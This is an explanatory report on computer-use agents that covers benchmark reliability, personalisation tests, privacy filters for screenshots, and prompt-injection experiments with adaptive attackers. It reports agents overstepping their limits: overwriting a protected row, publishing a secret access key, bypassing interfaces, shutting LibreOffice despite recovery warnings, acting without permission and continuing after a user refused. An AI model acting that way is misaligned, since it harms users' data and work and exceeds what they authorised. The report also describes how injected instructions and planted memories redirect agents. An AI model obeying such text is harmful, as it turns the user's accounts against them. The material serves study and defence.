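The two numbers in that calculation come from different runs. Opus 4.7 made the 318 calls and completed 13.9% of tasks, which implies a success rate of 99.4% per call. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% using about 482 calls, which implies 99.7%. All three estimates are close to 99.5%, and an agent with that success rate per step would finish a 30-step task about 86% of the time, close to the 83.5% that Opus 4.8 scores on OSWorld-Verified. An agent could therefore look almost ready on short tasks but fail most long ones, even if it is equally reliable at each step.

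By the same formula, an agent would need to be about 99.97% reliable per step to finish 90% of 318-step tasks. That means making one error in roughly 3,000 steps instead of one in 200.

Real errors are not independent, though. An agent that misreads the expense policy will probably apply the wrong account code to every receipt. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how early errors distort later choices and gradually pull an agent away from its goal. Not every error is fatal, either. If a click misses a button, the agent can see in the next screenshot that nothing happened and click again. A task can also fail when every click lands correctly, because the agent never opened an email that changed the task.

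A task's length also only partly determines how hard it is for an agent. XLANG Lab found that of the tasks a person could do in under half an hour, 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. In one of these tasks, a pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. A person can easily close it, but by the time the agent has analysed its screenshot and clicked, the close button has moved. More reliable clicking would not help, because the agent already clicks where it intends to.

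The 99.5% figure is best read as a summary of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It gives little information about where any particular run went wrong.

### What goes wrong

XLANG Lab read records of the runs and concluded that the agents tended to lose track of the job but rarely lacked the skill to click or write code. Some forgot requirements stated in the request, such as a file format or a naming rule.

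Others missed updates that arrived while they were working. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one colleague's approval of a purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Both failures would be easy to overlook in a spreadsheet that otherwise looked complete.

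Agents also guessed when they should have asked. In a visa application task, weaker agents submitted the form without the necessary financial evidence, even though the simulated user could have provided it. The act-ask-stop rule clearly calls for asking in this case. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. OSWorld 2.0 would be a weak test of that claim because only six of its tasks need a question.

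The last common failure was submitting work without checking it. Agents spent about 10% of their activity on verification and less than 7% on recovering from and repairing mistakes. In one task, they produced a plausible 3D model of a bracket from an engineering drawing, but its dimensions were wrong. Some agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

Ma and colleagues tested one remedy, a harness that splits the work among three roles: a manager that keeps a written record of the task, an executor that carries out one part at a time, and an auditor that inspects the result but can't change it. The manager records work as done only after the auditor confirms it. With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, completion on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. The harness also gave the model a separate command-line executor, so the auditing may not account for the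 whole gain. Still, the gain suggests that some failures come from how the harness organises the work and not only from the model.

XLANG Lab's analysis covers models from the first half of 2026, and newer models finish more tasks. The same kinds of failure may well persist, but they may no longer be as frequent.

### Damage along the way

A final-state check can miss harm done on the way to a correct result. XLANG Lab therefore added separate safety checks for side effects to some tasks. In one run, an agent successfully uploaded a software project but published a secret access key along with it. In another, the agent noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, leaving no free space.

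The researchers also examined all 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for cases where agents forced a task through. In about a third of the tasks, an agent bypassed the interface a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted data hidden inside an application. Not all of this is dangerous, since a direct command can be a sensible way to do a job. In a worse case, an agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings, which could have destroyed someone's unsaved work.

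These checks cover only a subset of the tasks, and XLANG Lab designed the benchmark mainly to measure task completion. Benchmarks such as OS-Blind test much more directly for harm from ordinary requests.

### Nearly finished work

Partial scores help developers distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that failed at the last check, but they are much less useful to the person who delegated the task. An expense claim that passes 26 of 27 checks would score 96%. If the failed check is the total, the finance department will either reject the claim or pay the wrong amount.

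The user also doesn't know which check failed. To find out, they would have to reopen the receipts, compare them with the bank charges and read the policy, which is much of the work they were trying to avoid. Better agents may make failures harder to notice at a glance, because their failed work looks more complete. The launch figures for Opus 4.8 imply that its unfinished tasks passed about 43% of their checks on average. The equivalent for Fable 5.1, on its modified tasks, is about 62%.

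Binary completion scoring can also be too harsh. A misnamed attachment fails the task just as a wrong total does, though most users would fix the name in seconds. How serious an error is depends largely on whether the agent has already pressed "Submit". An expense claim with the wrong total is a problem once it reaches the finance department, but the same claim left as a draft, with a note about the one receipt the agent couldn't match, might save the user an hour.

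## Tests of personalisation and of the private data it uses

An agent can operate a booking site correctly and still buy the wrong train ticket, because the right ticket depends on the user. OSWorld 2.0 found that agents tend to guess missing details when they should ask. Six benchmarks from 2026 test more closely how well agents adapt to a particular user. They also raise a privacy problem, because an agent learns about its user mainly by reading private data.

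### Four abilities, and four ways to know the user

Suppose the user who wants a ticket to York has a railcard. Its number is in an old email, so the agent only has to find it. The user has never said that they dislike early trains, so the agent has to infer this from two years of bookings. The agent can't learn from emails or bookings whether a friend is coming this time, and it has to notice that it doesn't know. It also has to act on what it learns without exceeding the request. If the user always stays at the same hotel in York, knowing this may help the agent choose an arrival time, but it doesn't authorise the agent to book a room.

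The simplest way to tell an agent about its user is to put the whole history in the model's context, the text and images it works from. This avoids search errors, but it sends the user's entire record to the model with every request. A memory system stores the history and retrieves only the entries that seem relevant, so it fails when the search picks the wrong ones. A learned profile condenses the history into short statements such as "prefers trains after eight", but it can drop exceptions and go out of date. The agent has to ask the user about anything that no record contains.

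### One simulated life

Jang and colleagues built MyPCBench around one invented user, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*. They filled a Linux desktop with his records, including 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 402 food deliveries. He is already logged in to 17 web applications that imitate services such as Gmail, Uber and Chase. The records are consistent, so a trip to Philadelphia appears as a room booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes and chat messages.

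The agents receive his name, email address and a list of the applications, but no information about his habits. The 184 tasks are adapted from requests in the online community around OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Of these, 64 require a single action, such as sending a colleague $100, and 48 require several applications, such as planning a party with a guest list, an invitation and a calendar entry. Another 25 involve comparing sources, for example to check whether he can afford two holidays, and 23 involve adding up or ranking records. The agent has to look up one fact in 13 tasks and infer a habit in 11, such as how much he usually tips on food deliveries.

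| Model | Binary completion, all tasks | Partial score | Binary completion, seven or more applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 completed 66% of the tasks that involved one application, but only 8 of the 22 that involved seven or more. Those tasks also take more steps, so the drop partly reflects their length, not just the difficulty of combining information about a person. Opus completed 9 of the 11 habit tasks and 7 of the 13 look-ups. It can clearly infer some habits, but the groups are too small to show that this is easier than finding facts.

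Across all six models, about three-quarters of the failures that Jang and colleagues classified came from stopping too early or never opening an application the task needed, which had little to do with misjudging the user. Invented personal details accounted for fewer than 4%.

MyPCBench does little to test the fourth ability, staying within the request. Its judge, a Gemini model, considers one requirement at a time and ignores everything else. An agent that completed the task but also messaged three colleagues would not be marked down unless a requirement forbade it.

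These results date from June 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The newer benchmarks below include some of them, on different tasks.

### Remembering what the user did

People often refer to something they did earlier without giving the details. A user might ask an agent to call the repairman a friend recommended, though the number appeared only once, in a chat last week. *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 118 such requests. To create the histories behind them, people used a simulated Android phone as they might in daily life, switching between applications and touching things by accident. The 29 recordings are 100 to 800 steps long.

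GPT-5.5 completed 23.7% of the tasks with no history, 67.0% with a running summary of the user's activity, and 73.7% with a memory system called AppMem. AppMem reads ten screenshots at a time and writes an entry for each application, recording what the user did and when, exact details such as prices, and whether the activity was finished. If the user later returns to something unfinished, AppMem merges the new entry with the earlier one. When a request arrives, the model selects the applications that seem relevant and reads only their entries, then tries others if something is still missing.

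Liu and colleagues compared more methods on one model, Qwen 3.5-397B:

| What the model could use | Binary completion |
|---|---|
| No history | 13.6% |
| A running summary | 35.6% |
| Rough clues from the user, on request | 39.0% |
| AppMem's entries, with a standard similarity search | 43.2% |
| AppMem's entries, with its own search by application | 52.5% |

With the running summary, 57.6% of tasks failed because the model lacked the necessary information, while only 6.8% failed even though the model had that information. A model writing a summary can't predict which detail a later request will need.

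AppMem does better partly because it keeps exact details, which also makes its memory more sensitive. Its instructions tell the model to record names, prices and even verification codes. Anyone who obtained that memory would get the useful parts of hundreds of screens without searching them.

### When to infer and when to ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent can infer from what it has to ask the user. Its 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 applications. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events and can message a simulated user. If the user asks for a table at their usual restaurant tomorrow, past reservations identify the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests.

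Claude Opus 5 did best, with average scores of 91.6% for carrying out the required operations, 76.3% for choices it could infer and 51.3% for choices it had to ask about. It got everything right in 47.7% of the tasks. The tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that only the user knew, but Opus 5 sent the user just 0.35 messages per task.

Ning and colleagues measured recall, the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its requests that covered a new ask-only detail. An agent that needs three details, makes four requests and covers two of the details has a recall of 67% and a precision of 50%. Opus 5 had a recall of 44.2% and a precision of 65.8%, so it failed to ask about most of the details it needed, and about a third of its requests were unnecessary.

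Sometimes an agent did not recognise that there was a choice to make. One agent was asked to book a round trip but given no dates, and it accepted the dates the booking application had filled in. In other runs the agent recognised that information was missing but guessed it. Qwen 3.8-27B often considered in its reasoning whether to ask the user, then decided not to.

A longer history did not fix this. Qwen's score on inferable choices rose from 35% with no history to 63% with the 50 most relevant events, then levelled off. As the history grew, the agent asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it also missed more of the necessary ones, and its recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Perhaps with a rich history it treated every missing detail as something it could infer from past events.

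Telling the agent to look for gaps and ask about them before starting helped much more. Claude Sonnet 5's task completion rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and its recall rose from 25.7% to 85.0%. Precision fell from 60.4% to 42.5%, and messages rose from 0.24 to 1.37 per task. This is roughly eight extra messages for each extra task completed, which many people would accept when booking a flight but not when ordering groceries.

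An earlier benchmark, *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found much the same weakness. It gave agents a log of a user's behaviour on an Android phone but hid the profile that listed the user's preferences. With clear instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94.4% of the easy tasks and 70.8% of the hard ones, but it completed only 44.2% of the 86 personalised tasks. Two-thirds of its personalised failures came from asking for too little clarification, and only 2% from identifying the wrong preference. But asking more questions is not enough by itself. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many as Sonnet and completed fewer tasks.

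KnowU-Bench also comes closest to testing whether an agent oversteps. In 64 of its tasks, the agent receives no request and must decide from the time, the place and the log whether to act, make a suggestion or do nothing. An agent may know that a user buys coffee every morning when they reach the office, but still not have permission to spend their money. Unwarranted action caused 60% of Sonnet's failures on these tasks, three times as many as wrongly doing nothing, and another 5% came from carrying on after the user had refused.

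### The same task for different people

MyPCBench and iPrefBench each have a single user, and KnowU-Bench has four. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept 74 web tasks fixed and varied who asked for them. A language model played 44 invented people: experts, older adults, young adults and busy practical users. It reworded each instruction as that person might put it and answered the agent's questions. The agent could learn about the person only from this conversation. It used text-based browser tools, so the benchmark doesn't test how well it reads a screen.

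Across nine models, average task completion, measured as the share of requirements met, fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. Completion was highest for experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest for older adults', at 0.402.

In 59.9% of the cases in which the score dropped, the agent worked on what the user had said but got some of it wrong. Requirements that the user left out explained only 17.1% of the cases by themselves. In 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop early, for example to review a draft, and the automatic check counted this as a failure. One simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped as asked and scored zero, although the user gave it five out of five.

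That example shows a problem with choosing an agent by its benchmark score. A cautious user should ask for a review before an irreversible step, yet an agent that ignored the request could score higher.

Li and colleagues then tried two remedies on GPT-6 Astra. Showing it the user's profile made little difference, and requiring it to ask at least one question changed completion from 0.434 to 0.421. A clarification step helped much more in iPrefBench, probably because iPrefBench deliberately removes necessary details, which questions can then recover. In PersonaCUABench, most of the loss came after the agent had received the requirement, and only 24% of agents' questions in the main experiment concerned something the user had left out.

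| Benchmark | What the agent knows about the user | Can it ask? | Users | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyPCBench | Whatever it finds in 17 logged-in applications | No | 1 | 55.4% of tasks completed (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| MemU-Bench | Raw screenshots and actions | Only in a side experiment | 29 recorded histories | 73.7% completed (GPT-5.5 with AppMem) |
| KnowU-Bench | A text log, but no profile | Yes | 4 | 44.2% of personalised tasks completed (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
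| iPrefBench | A text log of 3,051 events | Yes | 1 | 47.7% completed (Claude Opus 5) |
| PersonaCUABench | Only the conversation | Yes | 44 | Average completion fell from 0.689 to 0.441 |

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *PSPA-BENCH* more simply, by filling templates with preferences such as a product type and a price range. This produced 12,855 smartphone instructions for 100 personas. These instructions test whether an agent follows preferences it has been given, not whether it can discover them. On the most complex tasks, the best of 11 methods still completed only 43.5% of the steps that depended on a preference.

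### "Order me lunch"

One of KnowU-Bench's sample tasks shows how the four abilities work together. Aiden Lin, a fictional professor in Beijing, is short of time and wants a light lunch on a reasonable budget. The agent may use his preferred delivery app, or another one if it offers a better deal.

In the log, the user checked one lunch for peanut oil, ordered Kung Pao chicken without peanuts two days later, and made sure that a Japanese bowl had no peanut sauce. He ordered the bowl on an app called Tuantuan and paid with Alipay. The agent can safely infer that it should avoid peanuts, but it can't tell from those entries whether he is allergic or just dislikes them. Since a mistake could seriously harm him, the agent should check the ingredients and not rely on the name of the dish.

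Now suppose that Tuantuan's only quick, light meal is a salad with peanut dressing, while a rival app, Chilemei, has a plain chicken salad that costs slightly more. His history favours Tuantuan, but today's request relaxes that preference without relaxing the rule about peanuts. His hidden profile ranks avoiding the wrong food first, a practical price second and the preferred app third, so Chilemei is the right choice. An agent that repeated his most frequent order would get this wrong.

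What counts as a reasonable budget is less clear. If the log contains no prices, the agent could ask whether 45 yuan is acceptable. Asking which app he usually uses would waste his time, because that is already in the log, and asking him to choose a dish would leave much of the work to him.

The agent also has to avoid doing too much. He likes sugar-free cola, so adding one might please him, but he didn't ask for a drink. Joining a membership scheme to get a discount on this lunch would clearly be overreach.

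### How realistic the tests are

The invented users in these tests have tidier records than real people do. When the evidence for a habit in iPrefBench was weak or mixed, the reviewers changed the records until they supported a clear preference. KnowU-Bench adds about 25% irrelevant entries to its logs, but a language model wrote both the logs and the profiles behind them. Real histories contain gifts, shared accounts and purchases that people regret, so agents may infer habits less well from them. A model may also know something about Michael Scott from its training data, because he is a famous character.

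Another problem is that simulated users may not behave like real ones. Ning and colleagues found that 96.6% of their simulator's answers matched the hidden profile or instructions and gave no extra information. This shows that the simulator follows its script, but doesn't test whether people would behave the same way. Li and colleagues cite a study that replaced the simulated customers in another benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite, and they gave more complete information at the start. Real users may also ignore a question or answer it without thinking, which no test here measures. Li and colleagues also warn that their personas may contain stereotypes, so the low scores for simulated older users do not measure how well agents serve real older people.

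Errors by the model graders are a smaller concern. In iPrefBench, the grader agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria in 100 sampled runs. Liu and colleagues found over 95% agreement when they checked one model's results by hand. Errors at that rate could change the ranking of two models with similar scores, but they could not explain why agents do so much worse on personalised tasks than on clear instructions.

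The assumption that past behaviour shows what someone wants now is the hardest to defend. A person who has ordered noodles twenty times may be tired of them. iPrefBench includes 11 tasks in which the request contradicts an old habit and 10 in which recent behaviour has changed. Agents personalised less well on both groups than on the benchmark as a whole. They asked 2.3 times as many questions in 13 other tasks, where the usual option was unavailable. They responded much better to an obvious obstacle than to a sign that the user's preferences had changed. In the ordinary tasks, the grading still counts the established habit as correct and a question about it as unnecessary, though some users would want to be asked.

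### What a screenshot gives away

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes data minimisation as the requirement to collect, use or share only necessary personal information. Agents make this difficult because a request in ordinary language doesn't specify which data the task needs, and nobody may know until the task is under way.

A screenshot also captures whatever else is visible. If the ticket agent opens the mailbox to fetch a six-digit login code, the screenshot may include a clinic's message about test results and the first line of a friend's email, neither of which the task needs. The friend never agreed to share anything with an AI company, and the user may not realise that these messages were shared.

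Phone agents usually send these screenshots to models in the cloud because, as *PriMobiBench* (2026) explains, phones can't run highly capable vision models. The cloud models can also infer sensitive facts that no single screen shows, and a company could build a profile of the user that goes well beyond the task.

The agent may then pass information on to someone else. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests this using contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting where it was shared. A user's doctor may need to know about a medical condition, but a colleague who asks why a meeting moved does not. The tests use invented workspaces designed to stress agents, so the paper cautions against reading its leakage rates as estimates of real harm. People from different cultures and organisations may also disagree about which disclosures are appropriate.

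### PrivWeb

In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in China what they thought agents did with their data. Fourteen were men and all knew at least one agent well, so they were not typical users. Despite that familiarity, many had no clear idea of what the agents collected or who received it. Some guessed that companies trained models on their data or stored it in the cloud, but had no evidence either way. They saw screenshots as the main risk. To protect themselves, some used private browsing or cleared their browsing history, and one replaced names in work documents with codes and restored them afterwards. They wanted control over sensitive data and payments without having to supervise every step.

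The researchers then built PrivWeb, a filter that sits between the browser and the agent. When the agent requests a page, a small language model on the user's computer searches the page's text for 13 kinds of private information. PrivWeb removes this information before the agent receives the page or a screenshot of it. For financial details, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses, it pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access. It lists other types, including names and health information, in a side panel without pausing the agent, although many people would probably consider their health records more sensitive than their email address.

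In a test with 2,189 pieces of private information, the local model was right 75.4% of the time. It scored 100% for addresses, financial details and health information, but only 71.1% for online identities and 72.5% for identity numbers. The recorded sessions contained about 20 private items each, so at that rate the filter would get about five wrong per session. GPT-4o was right 82.1% of the time, but using it to find private data would mean sending that data to the cloud. The local model took 6.4 seconds per page. A typical task in the test had 19 steps, so filtering a new page at each step would add about two minutes.

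Fourteen people then tried PrivWeb alongside a version that showed warnings but gave no control, and another that did neither. Thirteen preferred the full version. They felt that it protected their personal information better than either alternative, and the study found no significant increase in mental effort. Warnings without control were more frustrating than the full version, and one participant said it was almost better not to be told anything at all.

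The differences in perceived control and willingness to use the system were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 14 participants. The larger concern is that these ratings measure how protected people felt rather than how protected they were. Participants seldom corrected the filter's mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant checking took too much effort or that participants assumed the agent needed the data. The filter also can't read text inside embedded PDFs or some graphics, so someone who trusts the filter may open pages they would otherwise have kept from the agent.

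### Hiding data without breaking the task

Removing private data can stop the agent from doing its job. In experiments in *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), masking private information in every screenshot an Android agent received lowered its task success. Success only partly recovered when the agent could see the private data that the task required, so some details that a filter classes as unnecessary evidently help the agent navigate.

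The researchers also tried replacing real values with plausible invented ones. This could work well when the agent only has to copy a value, as long as software on the device restores the real one before the form is submitted. It would work badly if the agent had to use the value, for example to find a restaurant near the user's home.

*CAPED* (2026) tries to keep the screen usable for the agent while hiding private data. It covers private regions with a marked overlay and replaces names with consistent labels, so the agent can still tell that two messages come from the same person. If the agent wants to use a covered region, CAPED can ask the user to reveal it for that one action. *MaskClaw* (2026) likewise decides, on the device, whether to allow access to information, mask it or ask the user, taking into account the task and who will receive the information. Both give the user more control,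 but each question adds to the interruptions that make people answer carelessly.

Filtering can be finer when an agent reads the accessibility tree, because software can remove one element without covering part of a screenshot. *Minim* (2026) scores each element for sensitivity and relevance to the task, then keeps it, passes on its function without its contents, or removes it. On 662 test cases, it cut the leakage of irrelevant information by 89.9% compared with sending the whole tree, while retaining about 12% of the elements. These figures don't measure how many tasks the agent can finish with the filtered tree.

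Histories may be easier to trim than screens. In iPrefBench, the 50 most relevant events, less than 2% of the log, helped Qwen with inferable choices as much as all 3,051 did. The data was tidy and invented, but the finding suggests that a personal agent doesn't have to send the model all the data it holds about someone each time. It could search the history on the user's own device and send only the few relevant events.

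### Keeping the data on the device

Local processing protects data better than a company's promise to handle it carefully, because the company can't store a screenshot, train on it or lose it in a breach if it never leaves the device. An agent also can't be tricked into revealing data that a filter removed before the model saw it.

The simplest arrangement would be to run the whole agent locally, but the agent would currently be less capable. Qwen 3.8-27B, which can fit on a well-equipped home computer but not on a phone, completed 26.2% of iPrefBench's tasks, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 5. On PersonaCUABench's text-based tasks, however, Qwen averaged about 0.50 on the personas' requests, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.43. Local agents may therefore become practical for some web tasks before they can handle a whole phone.

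A local filter with a cloud model puts less load on the device, but filtering well is difficult. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one, the time per page fell from 6.4 to 4.1 seconds, and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 58.9%. The filter also has to determine what a task needs before the agent has worked it out. If it hides too much, the agent fails or interrupts the user. If it lets through an image of a medical letter, the image can't be retrieved.

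Local processing also does not control what the agent does with the data it needs. An agent that runs entirely on the user's laptop can still paste a home address into the wrong form or mention a hospital appointment in a message to a client. Preventing such errors requires limiting what the agent can do as well as what it can see.

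## Experiments with hostile instructions on the screen

An agent might paste a home address into the wrong form by mistake or because a stranger instructed it to. Researchers and developers have tested agents against thousands of such hostile instructions, known as prompt injections. The results vary widely with the model, the kind of software and the attacker's persistence.

### One context for the user and the stranger

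A single screenshot of a ticket seller's page puts the fares, an advertisement and a passenger's review into the model's context, alongside the user's request. If the review includes an instruction meant for AI agents, the model itself has to distinguish it from the user's instructions.

Much other software avoids this problem by keeping commands and data apart. A well-designed booking database takes commands through one channel and passengers' names through another, so it never runs a name as a command. A language model, however, processes the request, the page and its own notes as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label a screenshot as web content, and developers train models to distrust instructions found there, but nothing guarantees that a model will distrust them every time. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison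 (2025), wrote that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". They argue that attackers can imitate any label a developer adds.

The agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because some are legitimate, such as a ticket site telling visitors to choose a return date or enter a railcard number. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes a similar point about tool documentation, which comes from outside but has to influence the agent for the tools to work.

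The other half of the problem is the agent's privileges. It can use the user's account and saved card, but the person who wrote the review can't. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with many more people able to mislead it. Anthropic considers browser agents especially exposed because any page, embedded document or advertisement can carry an attack, and because the agent can do many things that are useful to an attacker, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

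An injection can also persist after the agent leaves the page it came from. *JARVIS or Ultron?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats to computer-use agents, describes attacks that plant false records in an agent's memory for it to retrieve in a later task. Schneier and Raghavan add that a summary of a contaminated session may also contain the injection. So closing the page may not end the attack if the harness summarises long sessions or the agent keeps notes about its user for months.

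### From pop-ups to adaptive attackers

Early experiments, mostly from 2024 and 2025, tested whether such attacks worked at all. Some researchers added pop-ups to the simulated desktops and websites they used to measure task completion, and agents often clicked on ones that a person would have closed. Others planted instructions in web pages and files.

Fixed attacks like these become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of Claude Opus 5, notes that Claude models now score close to the maximum on most public injection benchmarks. Anthropic also cautions that a model can resist every known attack and still fall to a new one. It therefore tests its models against adaptive attackers, which revise their attacks after seeing how a model responds. The main one is Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan.

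Results can depend heavily on the attacker's strength. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when using extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), had resisted every attack by an earlier version of Shade on graphical desktops. A single attempt by a stronger version succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Grading errors can matter as much. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred on an older Gray Swan benchmark for agents that call tools. Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected errors in the grading, and in February Anthropic put the figure for a hundred attempts at 16.5%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because the February one covers only indirect injection, in which the hostile text comes from outside the user's request.

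### Results on desktops and in browsers

The table shows results from Anthropic's system cards of February, July and September 2026. The attacker had up to 200 attempts at each scenario in the desktop tests and ten in the browser tests. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. Results are with extended thinking unless the table notes otherwise.

| Model and test date | Surface | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
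|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Desktop | None | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February | Desktop | Injection detectors | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, September | Desktop | None | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5 without thinking, September | Desktop | None | 3.57% | 4 of 14 |
| Opus 5 without thinking, September | Desktop | Probes | 3.29% | 5 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Desktop | None | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
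| Opus 5, July | Browser | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July | Browser | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Browser | None | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Browser | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Probes scan incoming content and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines them with a classifier that can block a dangerous action before the harness carries it out, so an attack has to get past both. The classifier is a form of automatic review, which a later section evaluates.

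Opus 5 resisted attacks on desktops far better than Opus 4.6 had seven months earlier. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks had broken one of the 14 desktop scenarios when Opus 5 ran without thinking. Gray Swan then discovered that those runs had used thinking, and in September Anthropic corrected the number to four.

An agent's resistance to attack in one environment is a poor guide to its resistance in another. VentureBeat pointed out that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, while persistent attackers succeeded in most of its desktop scenarios. The effect of safeguards also varies by environment. In September's coding tests, probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 0.39%, but they made almost no difference on the desktop when the model ran without thinking. Perhaps hostile text is harder to detect in a picture of a screen than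 in a file.

A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In July's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, but in only nine against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

An attack may reach a different model from the one the user chose. When a session with Fable 5.1 triggers a safety filter for cybersecurity or biology, the product can switch to an older model. In the September browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks against Fable 5.1 came in sessions where the product had switched models.

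Stronger filtering can also interrupt legitimate work with false alarms. In February, Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with a version that produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. With Opus 4.6, the new version let attacks through in three of 389 test scenarios, compared with one for the old version. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a table of attack success rates shows only the increase in successful attacks, not the drop in false alarms.

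### What 17.8% and 78.6% mean together

The two February figures for Opus 4.6 look inconsistent at first. Suppose every attempt in every scenario had an independent 17.8% chance of success. The chance that all 200 attempts at a scenario failed would then be

(1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

which is practically zero, so the attacker should have broken every scenario. In fact it broke 78.6% of them. That percentage fits 11 out of 14, the number of desktop scenarios in Anthropic's later tests, which would mean that three withstood all 200 attempts.

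This is probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If scenario *s* has a success rate of *p*ₛ per attempt, the share broken after *k* independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ₛ)ᵏ across all scenarios. If *p*ₛ were zero in three scenarios and about 22.7% in the other eleven, the average would be 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, which are the figures Anthropic reported. The real success rates are surely less uniform. Shade's attempts also aren't independent, because it learns from its failures, but learning should help it break more scenarios, so it can't explain why some remained unbroken.

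A scenario in which 200 attempts all fail may still be unsafe. An attack with a 1.5% chance of success on each attempt would fail 200 times in a row about one time in twenty.

Attacks on Opus 5 without thinking were also unevenly successful across scenarios. The overall success rate of 3.57% means about 100 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in four scenarios, where the rate was about 12.5%. The average therefore describes none of the scenarios well, and it will mislead a user whose task resembles one of the vulnerable ones. Attackers who can choose their scenario will also choose the vulnerable ones.

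The single-attempt rate matters to a user whose agent passes a hostile advertisement once, while the rate after many attempts matters to someone whose mailbox is open to any number of messages from the same attacker. For Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the single-attempt rate by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but reduced the rate after many attempts by only about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The chance that an ordinary task goes wrong depends on how often agents encounter attacks, as well as on these success rates. These tests can't measure how often that happens, and Anthropic arranged its browser scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack. If one task in 10,000 involved a hostile page (an invented figure), and attacks on such pages worked 2% of the time, one task in 500,000 would go wrong. But attackers benefit from scale. In Anthropic's example, one email sent to a thousand inboxes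 could reach every agent that summarises them.

### What zero means

With auto mode, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. A result of zero still leaves some uncertainty. Let *q* be the share of all similar scenarios that ten attempts would break. If the 129 were an independent random sample, the chance of seeing no broken scenarios would be (1 − *q*)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

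*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

so the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would be wrong to use the 1,290 individual attempts instead and claim a limit of 0.23%, because ten attempts on the same page have much in common.

But the scenarios are not a random sample of the web, so even 2.3% is only a guide to how much a test of this size could show. The test is harder than ordinary browsing in one respect, because Anthropic chose strong attacks and made sure the agent encountered them. It may be easier in another, because an attacker who could practise on the current model with auto mode switched on might do better. Anthropic said in September that professional testers had developed the attacks in its 110-scenario version against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and that it had then reused them on newer models.

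One exception occurred in the September test, when a single attack on Claude Fable 5 succeeded despite auto mode after a filter had passed the session to an older model. Anthropic found that every successful attack in that test was in a low-severity scenario. A success rate alone wouldn't show this, because it counts a trivial unwanted action and a stolen password equally.

### How other developers' models compare

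Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is the best comparison across companies. The firm built it with several model developers, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in public competitions looked for attacks that would make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. Gray Swan then selected attacks that worked on several models. The benchmark also covers coding and tool-calling agents, so its overall scores don't describe computer-use agents alone.

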